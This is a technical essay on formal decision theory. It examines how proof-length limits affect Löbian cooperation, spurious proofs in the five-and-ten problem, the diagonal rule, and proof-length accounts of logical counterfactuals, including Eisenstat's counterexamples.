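Duclaux and colleagues conclude that agents with a proof-length limit can raise the limit but cannot use a stronger system. This is true in their framework, where all programs search in S, but a designer could give PrudentBot a second proof checker for S plus the axiom that S is consistent. The stronger system proves each Con(n) in about lg n symbols, by substitution. The second search would then succeed easily for large k, and S could verify its success in few symbols. The bounded Löb theorem should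 therefore give cooperation with FairBotₖ. This fits the claim by LaVictoire and colleagues that their theorems carry over to limited proofs "with the right parameters".

### Acting on a failure and proving it

An agent that finishes a search without finding a proof can take its default action without proving that the search failed. The difficulty arises when the agent or an opponent needs the failure as a step in a proof. The agent could add the failure to S as a true axiom, but an opponent that searches in the original S wouldn't have that axiom.

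Raising a search's limit makes its success easier to prove, since more proofs fit within the limit, but makes its failure harder to prove, because the failure of a longer search is a stronger claim. Two agents that raise their limits together may therefore never prove each other's failures. An agent has a better chance of proving its opponent's failure if its own limit is much higher. Pudlák's polynomial bound implies that FairBotₘ can prove that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates if m is at least a suitable power of k.

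Even a much higher limit may not be enough if the opponent searches in a stronger system. Pudlák conjectures that if a theory T proves that S is consistent, S has no polynomial-length proofs that T is free of contradictions up to length n. If he is right, an agent that searches in Peano Arithmetic would need proofs of more than polynomial length to show that a search in PA+1 fails. Proving the conjecture would prove that P ≠ NP. The conjecture doesn't cover every stronger theory. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* shows that Peano Arithmetic has polynomial-length proofs that there are no contradictions up to length n in a theory that adds only a weaker consistency axiom, which Peano Arithmetic can't prove either.

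## Spurious proofs in agents with a length limit

The difficulty of proving that a search fails largely determines which agents a spurious proof can mislead.

Spurious proofs can be short, so a limit on proof length does not always protect an agent from them. The original five-and-ten agent took the worse bill, the five, after an unlimited search. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the same agent a limited search and find that it still takes the five if the limit is high enough. Other agents with the same limit take the ten because they search in a different order or choose differently among the proofs they find.

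### Which argument comes first

Consider an agent Aₖ that acts on the first complete argument it finds. A complete argument for action a is a sentence of this form:

"if Aₖ() = a then Uₖ() = u, and if Aₖ() ≠ a then Uₖ() ≤ u".

In words, a yields u and no other action yields more. The agent considers only proofs of at most k symbols and takes the ten if it finds none. The world Uₖ calls Aₖ and returns the value of the bill that Aₖ takes.

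The natural argument for taking the ten is that it yields 10 and anything else yields at most 10. S can prove this from the code of Uₖ alone. The spurious argument, p(k), is that taking the five yields 5 and anything else yields at most 5. The statement p(k) is true exactly when the agent takes the five. If the agent takes the ten, Uₖ returns 10, so the second half of p(k) is false. If the agent takes the five, the second half is true because its premise, that the agent takes something else, is false.

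Suppose the agent first looks for arguments for the five, and turns to the ten only if it finds none.

1. Reason inside S, and suppose that p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols.
2. The agent's first search then finds this proof or another argument for the five. Either way, it takes the five.
3. So p(k) is true.

This reasoning is the same for every k, so one proof in S establishes ∀k: □ₖ p(k) → p(k). By Critch's theorem, p(k) then has a proof of at most k symbols for every k above some threshold k̂, and the agent takes the five. Raising the limit doesn't help this agent, because its search stops before it reaches the natural argument. Two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate for the same reason. Duclaux and colleagues write that the sentence each copy tries to prove "is true only if its own search succeeds".

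Now suppose the agent checks shorter texts first, whichever action they support. The natural argument has a short proof, since one general proof covers every k and substituting a particular k adds only about lg k symbols. Say it takes 3,000 symbols when k is a million. Step 2 then fails, because if the shortest proof of p(k) had 500,000 symbols, the agent would find the natural argument first and take the ten, making p(k) false. Such a proof can't exist if S is sound, but S can't prove its own soundness, so it can't rule this case out.

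Step 2 still fails if the premise covers only proofs of p(k) that are shorter than the natural argument. The length of these proofs could grow only in proportion to lg k, but the bounded Löb theorem requires a limit that grows faster than any multiple of lg k. S would also have to prove that no argument for the ten comes even earlier, which means proving that a search fails.

So an agent that searches in order of length won't take the five in this way, but that doesn't prove the agent safe. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, points out that a contrived proof system could produce a spurious conditional at the start of the search. The agent would act on it and so make it true. Slepnev made a similar point in the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011). (UDT is updateless decision theory, which Slepnev's agents are meant to formalize.)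 Someone who can adjust the formal system can set traps of this kind by making some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee based on proof length therefore depends on the details of the system.

### Collecting every proof before choosing

Slepnev's first agent, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, finishes its search and then acts on the theorem with the largest u.

Suppose k is large enough to allow a proof of the natural theorem "if A() = 10 then U() = 10". Then the agent acts on a theorem whose u is at least 10. Acting on it makes the theorem's premise true. If S is sound, U therefore returns at least 10, and that happens only if the agent takes the ten.

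This argument doesn't need to rule out spurious theorems. The agent may well find "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" near the end of its search, but that theorem has no effect because the natural theorem about the ten has a larger u. A spurious theorem could change the agent's choice only by giving the five a payoff above 10. The agent would then take the five and receive 5, so S would have proved something false.

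The guarantee fails if the natural proof about the ten exceeds the length limit by even one symbol. The agent may then find only the theorem about the five and act on it. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* calls the limit "a magic constant" because the world program alone doesn't determine what it should be.

### A proof searcher that gives bad advice

An agent could leave the search to another program and only check the proofs it receives. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, shows that this can go wrong even if every proof is valid. Here Q is the program that supplies the proof:

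```
U():   if A(Q()) = 1, return 5
       otherwise, return 10

A(P):  if P is a valid proof of
         "(A(Q()) = a → U() = u) and (A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u)"
         for some a and u, return a
       otherwise, choose by some other method
```

Action 2 is better. The sentence in quotation marks is a complete argument for a. It refers to A(Q()) instead of A(P) because a proof P that contained a statement about A(P) would have to contain all of P and more. Q avoids this because it is a program, and a short program can refer to itself and still return a long proof.

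Let X be the argument for action 1: "(A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5) and (A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5)". Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns it.

1. Suppose X is provable. Q then finds a proof and passes it to A.
2. A checks the proof, finds it valid and returns 1.
3. U returns 5. The first half of X is true, and the second half is true because its premise is false.
4. S can carry out this argument, so ⊢ □X → X. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ X.
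5. So Q does find a proof, and A takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

A would also have accepted a proof that action 2 yields 10 and no action yields more. Such a proof is easy to find, but Q skips it. Slepnev concludes that an agent can't trust a proof searcher just because its proofs are always valid, since valid proofs can lead the agent to any action.

The problem remains if Q considers only proofs of at most k symbols. The first three steps still work, and one proof in S covers every k, because Q looks only for a proof of X. By the bounded Löb theorem, Q finds a proof of X for every k above some threshold. Q doesn't need an exhaustive search to find one, since it could start by writing out the proof that Löb's argument provides and go through the other texts only if that one failed the check.

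### The same mistake by accident

Slepnev describes how an ordinary design decision can have the same effect as Q, which nobody would install on purpose. Suppose U runs a long computation before it returns 10. A proof that action 2 is best must account for this computation to establish that U returns 10. The spurious proof for action 1 doesn't need to, because once S has proved that the agent takes action 1, the second half of X follows, whatever U would return otherwise.

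A loop that takes 50 symbols to write can run for a billion steps. If the natural proof has to record every step, it grows by billions of symbols, while the spurious proof grows by about 50 each time it quotes the code of U. Demski and Garrabrant also observe that spurious proofs hardly grow when the world becomes harder to predict.

Suppose that, to save time, the designer makes the agent begin with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs. Action 1 comes first because its outcome involves no long computation. Like the agent that looked for arguments for the five first, this agent takes action 1 if there is a short enough argument for it, which is the only condition the bounded Löb theorem required.

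A length limit can make the problem of spurious proofs worse. If the limit k is a million symbols, no agent finds a natural proof of several billion symbols, not even one that collects every theorem before choosing.

Slepnev also considers a world where the long branch returns 0 instead of 10. Action 1 is then the right choice, and the agent may take it because of the spurious proof. A designer who tested the agent only in this world would not notice the flaw.

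### A car with a million-character limit

In one version of the five-and-ten problem, an autonomous car must choose between two routes. The fast route gets it to its destination at 1 p.m. and the slow one at 2 p.m. The car considers arrival times of 1, 2 and 3 p.m., so there are nine sentences of the form "if I take the fast route, I arrive at x, and if I take the slow route, I arrive at y". It puts them in a random order and, for each in turn, searches for a proof of up to a million characters. As soon as it finds a proof, it takes the route with the earlier arrival time in the proved sentence.

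Suppose the first sentence gives 3 p.m. for the fast route and 2 p.m. for the slow one. As with the two bills, a short enough proof of this sentence would send the car down the slow route and so make the sentence true. The example's author concluded, by Löb's theorem, that the car proves the sentence and takes the slow route.

A reader objected that Löb's theorem applies only to systems with proofs of unlimited length, whereas the car stops its proof search at a million characters. The author agreed that the limit complicates matters and pointed to Critch's work, but did not explain how it applies.

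The bounded theorem applies to cars of this design, although the objection is right about the ordinary theorem, whose premise covers proofs of any length. We can replace the million with k and keep the order of the sentences fixed. The car looks for a proof of the spurious sentence first, so one proof in S shows, for every k, that a short enough proof of the sentence would make it true. The car therefore takes the slow route whenever k is above some threshold.

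Nobody has calculated whether that threshold is below a million. If it were ten million, the theorem would not apply to a limit of a million, although a short enough spurious proof might still exist.

The spurious sentence only has to come before every sentence that favours the fast route. If ties go to the fast route, six of the nine sentences favour it and three favour the slow one. The order among those three doesn't matter, because a proof of any of them would send the car down the slow route. In a random order, the chance that the spurious sentence comes before all six is one in seven. If one of the six comes earlier, S would have to prove that the search for it fails, and the argument no longer works.

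The same reader also objected, correctly, that every search in the original version would have failed. The car looked for a proof that each sentence was consistent with its model of the world, but S can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that any sentence is consistent with S either. The author changed the design so that the car looks for proofs of the sentences themselves.

### The first payoff on the list

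In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) works out exactly how the search order determines the action for one type of agent. For each action a, this agent goes through a list of possible payoffs and records the first u for which S proves "if A() = a then U() = u". It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The agent has no limit on proof length because it can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a sentence is provable.

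The payoff the agent records for an action a is always either the true one or the first one on the list. The conditional with the true payoff is provable from the world's code. If the agent records a different payoff, S proves two conflicting conditionals about a, and therefore proves that the agent doesn't take a. S then proves every conditional about a, including the one with the first payoff on the list.

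Benson-Tilsen's theorem gives these results for the two bills, with possible payoffs of 0, 5 and 10 and ties going to the ten:

| First payoff on the list for the five | First payoff on the list for the ten | Bill the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 | 0 | Five |
| 0 | 0 | Ten |
| Any | 5 or 10 | Ten |

To see why the first row goes wrong, suppose S proves that the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent then records 0 for the ten. For the five it records either 5 or the first payoff on the list, which is at least 5. It therefore takes the five, so what S proved is true. By Löb's theorem, S does prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. The argument also works without the oracle. With a limit of k symbols, it applies to any proof of up to k/2 symbols that the agent doesn't take the ten, because the remaining symbols are enough to derive the conditional when k is large.

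One remedy, suggested by the last row, is to put the highest possible payoff first on every list. If the agent then finds a proof that it doesn't take the ten, it records the highest payoff for the ten. Benson-Tilsen proves that this is the only order that guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs are. This order has the same effect as the diagonal rule, which handles such proofs directly.

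### The diagonal rule with a limit

Nesov introduces the rule through the halting problem. If some program could predict whether any given program halts, an agent could run it on the agent's own code and then do the opposite of the prediction. An agent can treat a prediction of its own action in the same way:

```
A():  look for a proof in S, of at most N symbols, of
        "A() ≠ a", where a is any of the actions
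      if there is one, return that a at once
      otherwise, look for theorems "A() = a → U() = u"
        and choose among them
```

N is the guarded length. If S is consistent, it has no proof within this length that the agent avoids any of its actions:

1. Suppose there is such a proof for at least one action. The agent's first search then succeeds. Let b be the action in the first proof it finds.
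2. The agent returns b.
3. The agent's run is finite, so S can verify it step by step and prove A() = b.
4. S has also proved A() ≠ b, so S is inconsistent.

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev's agent applies the rule to proofs of any length by consulting an oracle. Step 3 can't be used for this agent because S can't verify all of the oracle's answers. Slepnev first wrote that the agent would make S inconsistent, then changed this to "unsound" after a reader corrected it.

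The rule never leads a consistent agent to take an action, because its presence in the code is enough to exclude the proofs that would trigger it.

To block spurious conditionals, N has to be larger than the length of the proofs the agent acts on. Suppose the natural theorems about the two bills have proofs of at most L symbols. If the spurious theorem "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" did too, combining it with the natural theorem about the ten would prove A() ≠ 10 in at most 2L + c symbols, where c covers the last few steps. That proof can't exist if N is at least 2L + c, so the spurious theorem can't have a proof of L symbols or fewer. The agent searches in order of length, finds both natural theorems by the time it reaches L, and takes the ten.

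With L = 3,000 and c = 200, the agent needs a guarded length of 6,200. A guarded length of 3,000 would stop the agent from proving outright that it won't take the ten, but the combined proof could be longer than 3,000, and the rule would then not apply to it.

The designer has to know L to choose N, which Nesov presents as a drawback of doing without an oracle. A commenter pointed out that N is part of the agent's code, so raising N can lengthen proofs about the agent and thereby increase L. This is harmless if the proofs just mention N, because writing N takes only about lg N symbols, and N soon outgrows the added length. But if a proof about the world has to follow the agent's search step by step, L may grow faster than N, and then no N is large enough. Nesov agreed that this could happen and said the method needs a bound on L that still holds after N is raised.

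### Measuring the length first

Another design avoids having to know L in advance. The agent works as follows:

1. It searches for proofs of "if A() = a then U() = u" until it has at least one for every action. L is the length of the longest proof found.
2. It searches all proofs shorter than f(L) for one of "A() ≠ a", where f is a fast-growing function such as 10ᴸ. If it finds one, it returns that a at once.
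3. Otherwise, it returns the action with the highest u from step 1.

The agent has no fixed length limit, but each of its searches ends when it has found a proof for every action. If some action has no such proof, step 1 never ends.

Suppose a world returns 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2, and step 1 produces the spurious theorem "if A() = 2 then U() = 0". The proof of this theorem has at most L symbols, but probably more than the code of U, because a proof has to include the statement it proves. In such a simple world, the natural proof that action 2 yields 10 isn't much longer than the code, so it is far shorter than 10ᴸ symbols. Together, the two proofs give a proof of A() ≠ 2 that is also shorter than 10ᴸ symbols. Step 2 would therefore find a proof that the agent avoids an action, which is impossible if S is consistent. So step 1 finds only natural theorems, and the agent takes action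 2.

The function f determines how much longer than the spurious proof the natural one may be. Suppose the spurious proof has L = 1,000 symbols and combining it with the natural proof takes another 100:

| Guarded length f(L) | Longest natural proof that still rules out the spurious one |
|---|---|
| L + 1 | None |
| 3L | About 1,900 symbols |
| L² | About 998,900 symbols |
| 10ᴸ | Almost 10¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols |

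One reader asked why L + 1 wouldn't be enough. Many spurious proofs, including those from Löb's theorem, first prove A() ≠ a and then derive an arbitrary payoff for a. The proof of A() ≠ a is part of the spurious proof, so it is no longer than L. The agent's designer agreed that L + 1 would probably work in practice, and said that a faster-growing function mainly made it easier to prove things about the agent.

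A guarded length of L + 1 still leaves gaps. A proof can assume A() = 2, reach a contradiction and conclude U() = 0 without stating A() ≠ 2. Stating it may take five more symbols, so the rule would miss it. A spurious proof might also lead to a contradiction only when combined with the natural proof, as in the table. If the two proofs have 1,000 and 1,010 symbols, a guarded length of 1,001 covers neither the natural proof nor the combination, and a difference of ten symbols is no reason to prefer the shorter proof. With f(L) = 10ᴸ, a natural proof of similar length would expose the spurious one, so a spurious proof can go undetected only if any competing theorem about the same action has a vastly longer proof.

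The agent needs too much computation to run in practice. For L = 1,000, step 2 has to go through all texts of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. The guarantee also depends on how U is written. Replacing U with a program that returns the same values can make the natural proof longer than f allows, and then the argument fails.

### What the rule doesn't exclude

The diagonal rule does not rule out long proofs about the agent. The agent's run is finite, so S can always prove which action it takes by going through the run step by step, but that proof has more than N symbols.

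This matters if the agent accepts proofs from elsewhere. Suppose A applies the rule with a fixed N before it checks a proof from Q. For any fixed N, S can prove that the rule doesn't trigger by going through every text of at most N symbols. With this fact added, the earlier argument about Q works again. If X has a proof within Q's limit, A accepts it and X is true. So if Q's limit is high enough, Q still finds a proof of X and A still takes the worse action. That proof is too long to trigger the rule, and Q's limit may have to be astronomically larger than N.

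A guarded length that grows with the length of the proof that A receives does help. A proof of X, combined with a proof that U returns 10 for action 2, shows that A doesn't take action 2. If the guarded length covers both proofs, the rule would make A contradict a proof in S, so no such proof of X can exist.

The rule also hides the agent's action from other programs that use S. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a proof that the agent cooperates can be extended by a few symbols to a proof that it doesn't defect. If N is slightly larger than k, FairBotₖ therefore can't prove that the agent cooperates, and it defects. Nesov notes that removing all predictability would hurt both players, but that conditionals such as "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" remain provable under the rule. An agent that relies on such conditionals can still cooperate. FairBotₖ needs an unconditional proof, so it can't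 cooperate with such an agent unless k is larger than N or only slightly smaller.

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent deliberately undermines its self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that an agent able to edit its code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. The obvious equivalent is to take any action that has probability 0, but in one framework this may raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal.

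Even a very large guarded length doesn't exclude every misleading conditional. The rule exposes a false payoff for an action only if S has a short enough proof that the agent avoids that action. S may have no such proof if the natural theorem about the action is missing or its proof is too long. The agent can then act on the false payoff without triggering the rule.

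## Proof length as a guide to what would follow from an action

The diagonal rule keeps an agent from acting on some false payoffs, but it doesn't explain what makes a payoff false. When an agent takes the five, S can prove both "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" and the spurious "if A() = 10 then U() = 0", but only the first describes what would have happened if the agent had taken the ten.

A claim about what would follow if something mathematically false were true is a logical counterfactual. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such claims "counterpossibles" and argue that decision theory needs them because the standard theories of choice can't be used to describe an idealized decision procedure.

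Both conditionals are true and provable, but their proofs differ in length. The first follows from one line of U's code. The second requires a proof that the agent doesn't take the ten, and that proof may have to cover the agent's entire search. Perhaps one should believe the conditional with the much shorter proof.

### Garrabrant's conjecture

Scott Garrabrant put this idea forward in May 2015, at a decision theory workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley:

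Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ.

Most participants expected it to be false, but they couldn't find a good counterexample, and it became known as the "Trolljecture".

Garrabrant left three terms informal, including "legitimate counterfactual consequence", which has examples but no definition. One example uses 3SAT, a logic problem that has a fast algorithm only if P = NP. "If 3SAT had a fast algorithm, P would equal NP" is legitimate whether or not P equals NP. It would not be legitimate to say "If 3SAT had a fast algorithm, P would not equal NP", even though this is true as an ordinary conditional if no such algorithm exists.

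"Much shorter" could provisionally mean half as long, unless someone finds a counterexample. A stricter definition would require the longer proof to have more than F(L) symbols, where L is the length of the shorter proof and F is a fast-growing computable function.

Garrabrant also didn't specify a proof system. Suppose S can't prove φ → ¬ψ, but a stronger system proves it in a few lines, and people reject ψ as a consequence of φ because of that short proof. Garrabrant didn't want to count such a case as a counterexample.

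### Eisenstat's counterexample

Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample that turns on the consistency of S, which here is Peano Arithmetic. The simplified version, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, uses this world and agent:

```
U():  if A() = 1:
          if S is consistent, return 10
          otherwise, return 0
      otherwise, return 5

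A():  if S proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", return 1
      otherwise, return 2
```

Neither is an ordinary program, because the search has no limit, but arithmetic can define both.

S is consistent, so action 1 would intuitively yield 10. S nevertheless proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 0". A slightly simplified version of Eisenstat's argument runs as follows, inside S:

1. Suppose A() = 1. The agent returns 1 only if its search succeeds, so S proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10".
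2. S can verify that the search succeeded, so S also proves A() = 1. Together, the two theorems give U() = 10.
3. U returns 10 only if S is consistent. So S proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S is then inconsistent.
5. So U returns 0.

The opposite conditional, "if A() = 1 then U() ≠ 0", has no proof in S. If it had one, S would also prove "if A() = 1 then U() = 10", because 10 is the only other payoff for action 1. The agent would then take action 1, and S would prove its own consistency as in steps 2 and 3. So the agent's search fails, and the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

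One conditional therefore has a proof and its opposite has none, so the difference in proof length is as large as possible. According to the conjecture, the agent would have received 0 for action 1, and S would have been inconsistent. Eisenstat allows that someone might give some weight to both 0 and 10 in this imaginary case. But it would be surprising if the right account of counterfactuals implied the less intuitive answer with certainty.

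Eisenstat locates the fault in step 1, the inference from the action to the success of the search. Because the search causes the action, this inference runs backward from effect to cause. It is valid in logic, but it isn't how we work out the consequences of an action. In a causal model, we work out what would happen if a barometer's needle were pushed to "storm" by first cutting the link from the weather to the needle, so that the new reading implies nothing about the weather. Eisenstat's example shows that logic has no good equivalent of this cut.

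Benja Fallenstein pointed to a similar example that doesn't mention consistency, in which the agent follows the diagonal rule. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if S doesn't prove that the agent avoids it, and 0 if S does. Inside S, suppose the agent takes action 1. If the diagonal rule made it do so, S proves that the agent avoids action 1, and the payoff is 0. Otherwise, the agent found a proof that action 1 yields 10, which would be a proof that A() = 1 implies "S doesn't prove A() ≠ 1". By the second incompleteness theorem, S would then prove A() ≠ 1, so the payoff is again 0. S therefore proves that action 1 yields 0, although it would really yield 10.

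### The counterexample with a search limit

One could object that Garrabrant meant to exclude this kind of case. S can't prove that action 1 yields 10, but S plus the axiom that S is consistent proves it from the code of U in a few lines.

Eisenstat also gives a version in which S proves both conditionals. The agent now searches only proofs of up to n symbols, and U stays the same.

The misleading proof still works, because none of its steps depends on how long the search is. One general proof covers every n, so the length of the proof for a particular n grows only logarithmically with n. If the general proof has 5,000 symbols, the proof for n = 1,000,000 might have 5,200 and the one for n = 10¹² might have 5,400.

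"If A() = 1 then U() = 10" can't have a proof of n symbols or fewer, because the agent would find it and take action 1, and S would then prove both U() = 10 and U() = 0. S does have a longer proof, which goes through the agent's finite search to the end, shows that A() isn't 1, and can then derive any payoff for action 1. "If A() = 1 then U() ≠ 0" can't have a much shorter proof, since a few extra lines would turn it into a proof of "if A() = 1 then U() = 10". So for n = 1,000,000, the misleading proof has a few thousand symbols and the opposite one has close to a million or more.

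The opposite proof can have length polynomial in n, because it doesn't have to go through every text of up to n symbols. A successful search would give a contradiction in S of length at most polynomial in n, and Pudlák's upper bound provides a polynomial-length proof that no such contradiction exists. The misleading proof grows only like log n, so the gap between the two is roughly exponential. If "much shorter" is taken to require a larger gap, the agent can be changed slightly to search proofs of up to F(n) symbols, where F is a computable function that grows as fast as required. The misleading proof still grows only like log n, while the opposite proof needs roughly F(n) symbols or more.

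Garrabrant's exclusion, as worded, doesn't cover this version, since S proves both conditionals. But adding the consistency of S as an axiom still gives the correct conditional a short proof, and a later repair was based on this.

### Does the misleading conditional have a defence?

Workshop participants had discussed whether counterfactuals depend on a state of knowledge. People are confident that Peano Arithmetic is consistent whatever the agent does. A reasoner restricted to Peano Arithmetic doesn't know this, so relative to its knowledge, perhaps action 1 would lead to 0. One commenter imagined the agent thinking that if it freely chose action 1, it would make arithmetic inconsistent, but mostly didn't accept this defence.

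Eisenstat considered the reply but doubted it. If Peano Arithmetic were just too weak to settle what follows from action 1, it should not prove any particular outcome. Instead it does prove one, as though the agent controlled whether arithmetic is consistent. Weakness could explain why the correct conditional has no proof, but not why the false one does.

Another commenter questioned the converse of the conjecture, which says that every legitimate consequence shows a difference in proof length. Subtracting 100 from both sides of the false equation 5263 = 3126 gives 5163 = 3026, which seems a legitimate consequence. But S can also quickly prove that 5163 ≠ 3026, so the opposite conditional has a short proof too. The false equation also leads to a contradiction in a few steps, and therefore to the claim that some map needs five colours, which nobody would call a legitimate consequence. When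 the premise is this easy to refute, everything follows from it quickly, so proof length no longer distinguishes legitimate consequences from other statements.

Garrabrant offered only a sufficient condition, so a false converse doesn't refute the conjecture, but it does mean that proof length can't provide a complete definition.

A third suggestion was to judge theories of counterfactuals by how well agents using them do in prediction problems, where it is at least clear what counts as winning. The intuition about Eisenstat's example is strong enough without such a test, because an agent that trusts the misleading conditional gets 5 when it could have gotten 10.

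### Comparing proofs from an impossible premise

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* presents a repair that grew out of conversations with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later workshop. It replaces the comparison of two conditionals with a number between 0 and 1. Let T be a set of axioms, which may be inconsistent, and let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from T, or infinity if there is none. The valuation of φ is

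ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ)).

If T proves φ but not ¬φ, the valuation is 1. If T is inconsistent, it proves both, and the valuation is close to 1 when the proof of φ is much shorter than the proof of ¬φ. For example, if the proof of φ has 500 symbols and the proof of ¬φ has 50,000, the valuation is about 0.99.

To evaluate action 1 in Eisenstat's first example, let T contain Peano Arithmetic, A() = 1 and the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. These axioms contradict one another, because consistency implies that the agent takes action 2. But proving U() = 10 only requires reading the code of U, while proving U() = 0 requires the second incompleteness theorem. So 10 gets a valuation near 1 and 0 gets a valuation near 0, unless there is a much shorter proof that U() = 0.

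The general proposal uses a series of systems, each adding the axiom that the previous one is consistent, so PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. The revived conjecture was that for large enough N, the correct payoff for action a is the one with a high valuation when T is PA+N together with A() = a. The conjecture covers only agents and worlds whose behaviour depends on what such systems prove, and it concerns an outside observer's counterfactuals. An agent that chose by these valuations would be a different agent, and the proposal doesn't cover it.

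A commenter showed that at most one payoff can have a valuation well above 2/3. Proofs that U() = 10 and that U() = 0 combine into a contradiction, so if the shortest contradiction has M symbols, at least one of the two proofs must have about M/2 symbols or more. The negation of the statement it proves has a proof of at most about M symbols, since anything follows from a contradiction. The valuation of that payoff is therefore at most about M / (M/2 + M) = 2/3.

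### How closely the valuations resemble probabilities

The probabilities of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" add up to the probability of φ. The valuations approximately satisfy this rule if φ, ψ or one of their negations has a proof much shorter than M. If that proof has m symbols, the error is at most a constant multiple of m/M. For example, if φ has a proof of m symbols, any proof of ¬φ must have at least about M − m symbols, because the two proofs together give a proof of a contradiction. The valuation of φ is then nearly 1, and the rest of the argument is a check of cases.

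The rule can fail when all the proofs are long. Suppose M = 6,000, φ has a proof of 3,000 symbols, and an unrelated sentence θ has a proof of 2,000. Let ψ be "φ and θ", which has a proof of about 5,000 symbols, and suppose proving any of the negations takes about 6,000.

| Sentence | Shortest proof | Shortest disproof | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 3,000 | 6,000 | 0.67 |
| φ and ψ | 5,000 | 6,000 | 0.55 |
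| φ and not ψ | 6,000 | at least 2,000 | at least 0.25 |

The last two valuations add up to at least 0.80, although the valuation of φ is only 0.67. Yet S can easily prove that ψ implies φ.

No valuation from an inconsistent T is exactly 0 or 1. If M counts steps, and deriving a sentence from a contradiction takes one more step, every valuation lies between 1/(M + 2) and (M + 1)/(M + 2). This range widens as M grows, which is plausible for some premises. A mathematician can say a good deal about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because its proof is very long, but hardly anything about what would follow if 1 + 1 were 3.

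Naive set theory is an exception, because its axioms lead to Russell's paradox in a few lines, yet mathematicians reasoned sensibly with them before anyone noticed. A commenter suggested measuring length by the time a particular search procedure takes to find a proof. The proof of the paradox would then have counted as long for human mathematicians, but the counterfactuals would depend on who does the searching.

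### A second counterexample

The repair also failed. Eisenstat chose a sentence X so hard to settle that any proof of X or ¬X would be far longer than L symbols. Action a yields 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, while action b yields 5. The agent takes a if it finds a proof of fewer than L symbols that a yields 10, and otherwise takes b. Since it can't settle X within that limit, it takes b.

We now evaluate action a with T as Peano Arithmetic plus A() = a and the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is sound. A() = a implies that the agent found its proof. By soundness, what it proved is true, so U() = 10. This derivation takes a few lines whether X is true or false. A proof that U() = 0 would have to establish ¬X or derive a contradiction some other way, and there seems to be no quick method for either. The valuation therefore favours 10 even when X is false and action a would have yielded 0.

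*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes this as a counterexample to a stronger conjecture, with soundness in place of consistency, but later adds that the revived conjecture also fails. Consistency is enough if a finite calculation would settle X. If the agent found its proof, Peano Arithmetic proves both A() = a and X. If X were false, the calculation would also give a proof of ¬X, and Peano Arithmetic would be inconsistent. So X is true, and U() = 10.

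One commenter at first found the answer 10 acceptable, since an agent of this kind takes a only when X has a proof. The commenter later recognised this as the same backward reasoning, from the action to the existence of a proof, that had broken the original conjecture. An alternative is to replace every copy of the agent's code in U with the action a and see what U returns. This gives the right answer here, but it ignores other programs whose choices depend on the same mathematical facts. If a differently written program in U runs an equivalent search, the replacement leaves that program's action unchanged. Connecting the two programs requires inferring something about the search from the first agent's action, which is backward reasoning again.

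### Counterfactual Induction

Counterfactual Induction uses proof lengths in a market for mathematical sentences. It builds on logical induction, a method that treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share worth $1 if the sentence is true. Traders look for mispriced shares, and the prices adjust so that no efficient trader can keep making money.

Ordinary conditional probabilities from such a market are unreliable when the condition is false, because the market soon gives the condition a tiny probability. A conditional probability is one price divided by another, so when both are tiny, a trader can change the ratio with almost no money. Counterfactual Induction therefore sets a separate price for each pair of a hypothesis H and a sentence φ. H is a finite set of sentences that may be inconsistent, as long as the inconsistency cannot be proved using propositional logic alone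 (the rules for "and", "or" and "not").

The market needs a true value for each share to pay out. The first candidate was a ratio:

V(φ) = (length of the shortest contradiction from H and φ) / (length of the shortest contradiction from H).

The value of a sentence φ given H is the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from H and φ together, divided by the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from H alone. φ gets a low value if the first proof is much shorter than the second. The values of φ and ¬φ should add up to 1, but they add up to 2 when φ has nothing to do with H, because both ratios are then 1. If H and φ are consistent, neither proof exists, and the ratio is infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined.

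So the ratio became an upper limit on the value instead of the value itself. For that to work, the limits for φ and ¬φ must add up to at least 1. The proposal counts length so that a disproof of φ with L symbols and a disproof of ψ with L′ symbols give a disproof of "φ or ψ" with L + L′. A further problem arises when ψ is equivalent to ¬φ but the equivalence takes a very long propositional proof. φ and ψ may then have short disproofs while H has only a long one, and the limits add up to less than 1. The final definition therefore makes propositional reasoning free in the denominator. It allows any function V, with values from 0 to 1, that meets five conditions:

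1. V(φ) is at most the length of the shortest contradiction from H and φ, divided by the length of the shortest contradiction from H and any one sentence that follows from H by propositional logic.
2. Sentences that are propositionally equivalent given H have the same value.
3. V(φ) + V(¬φ) = 1.
4. V(H) = 1, where H stands for all its sentences joined by "and".
5. V(φ) + V(ψ) ≥ V(φ or ψ).

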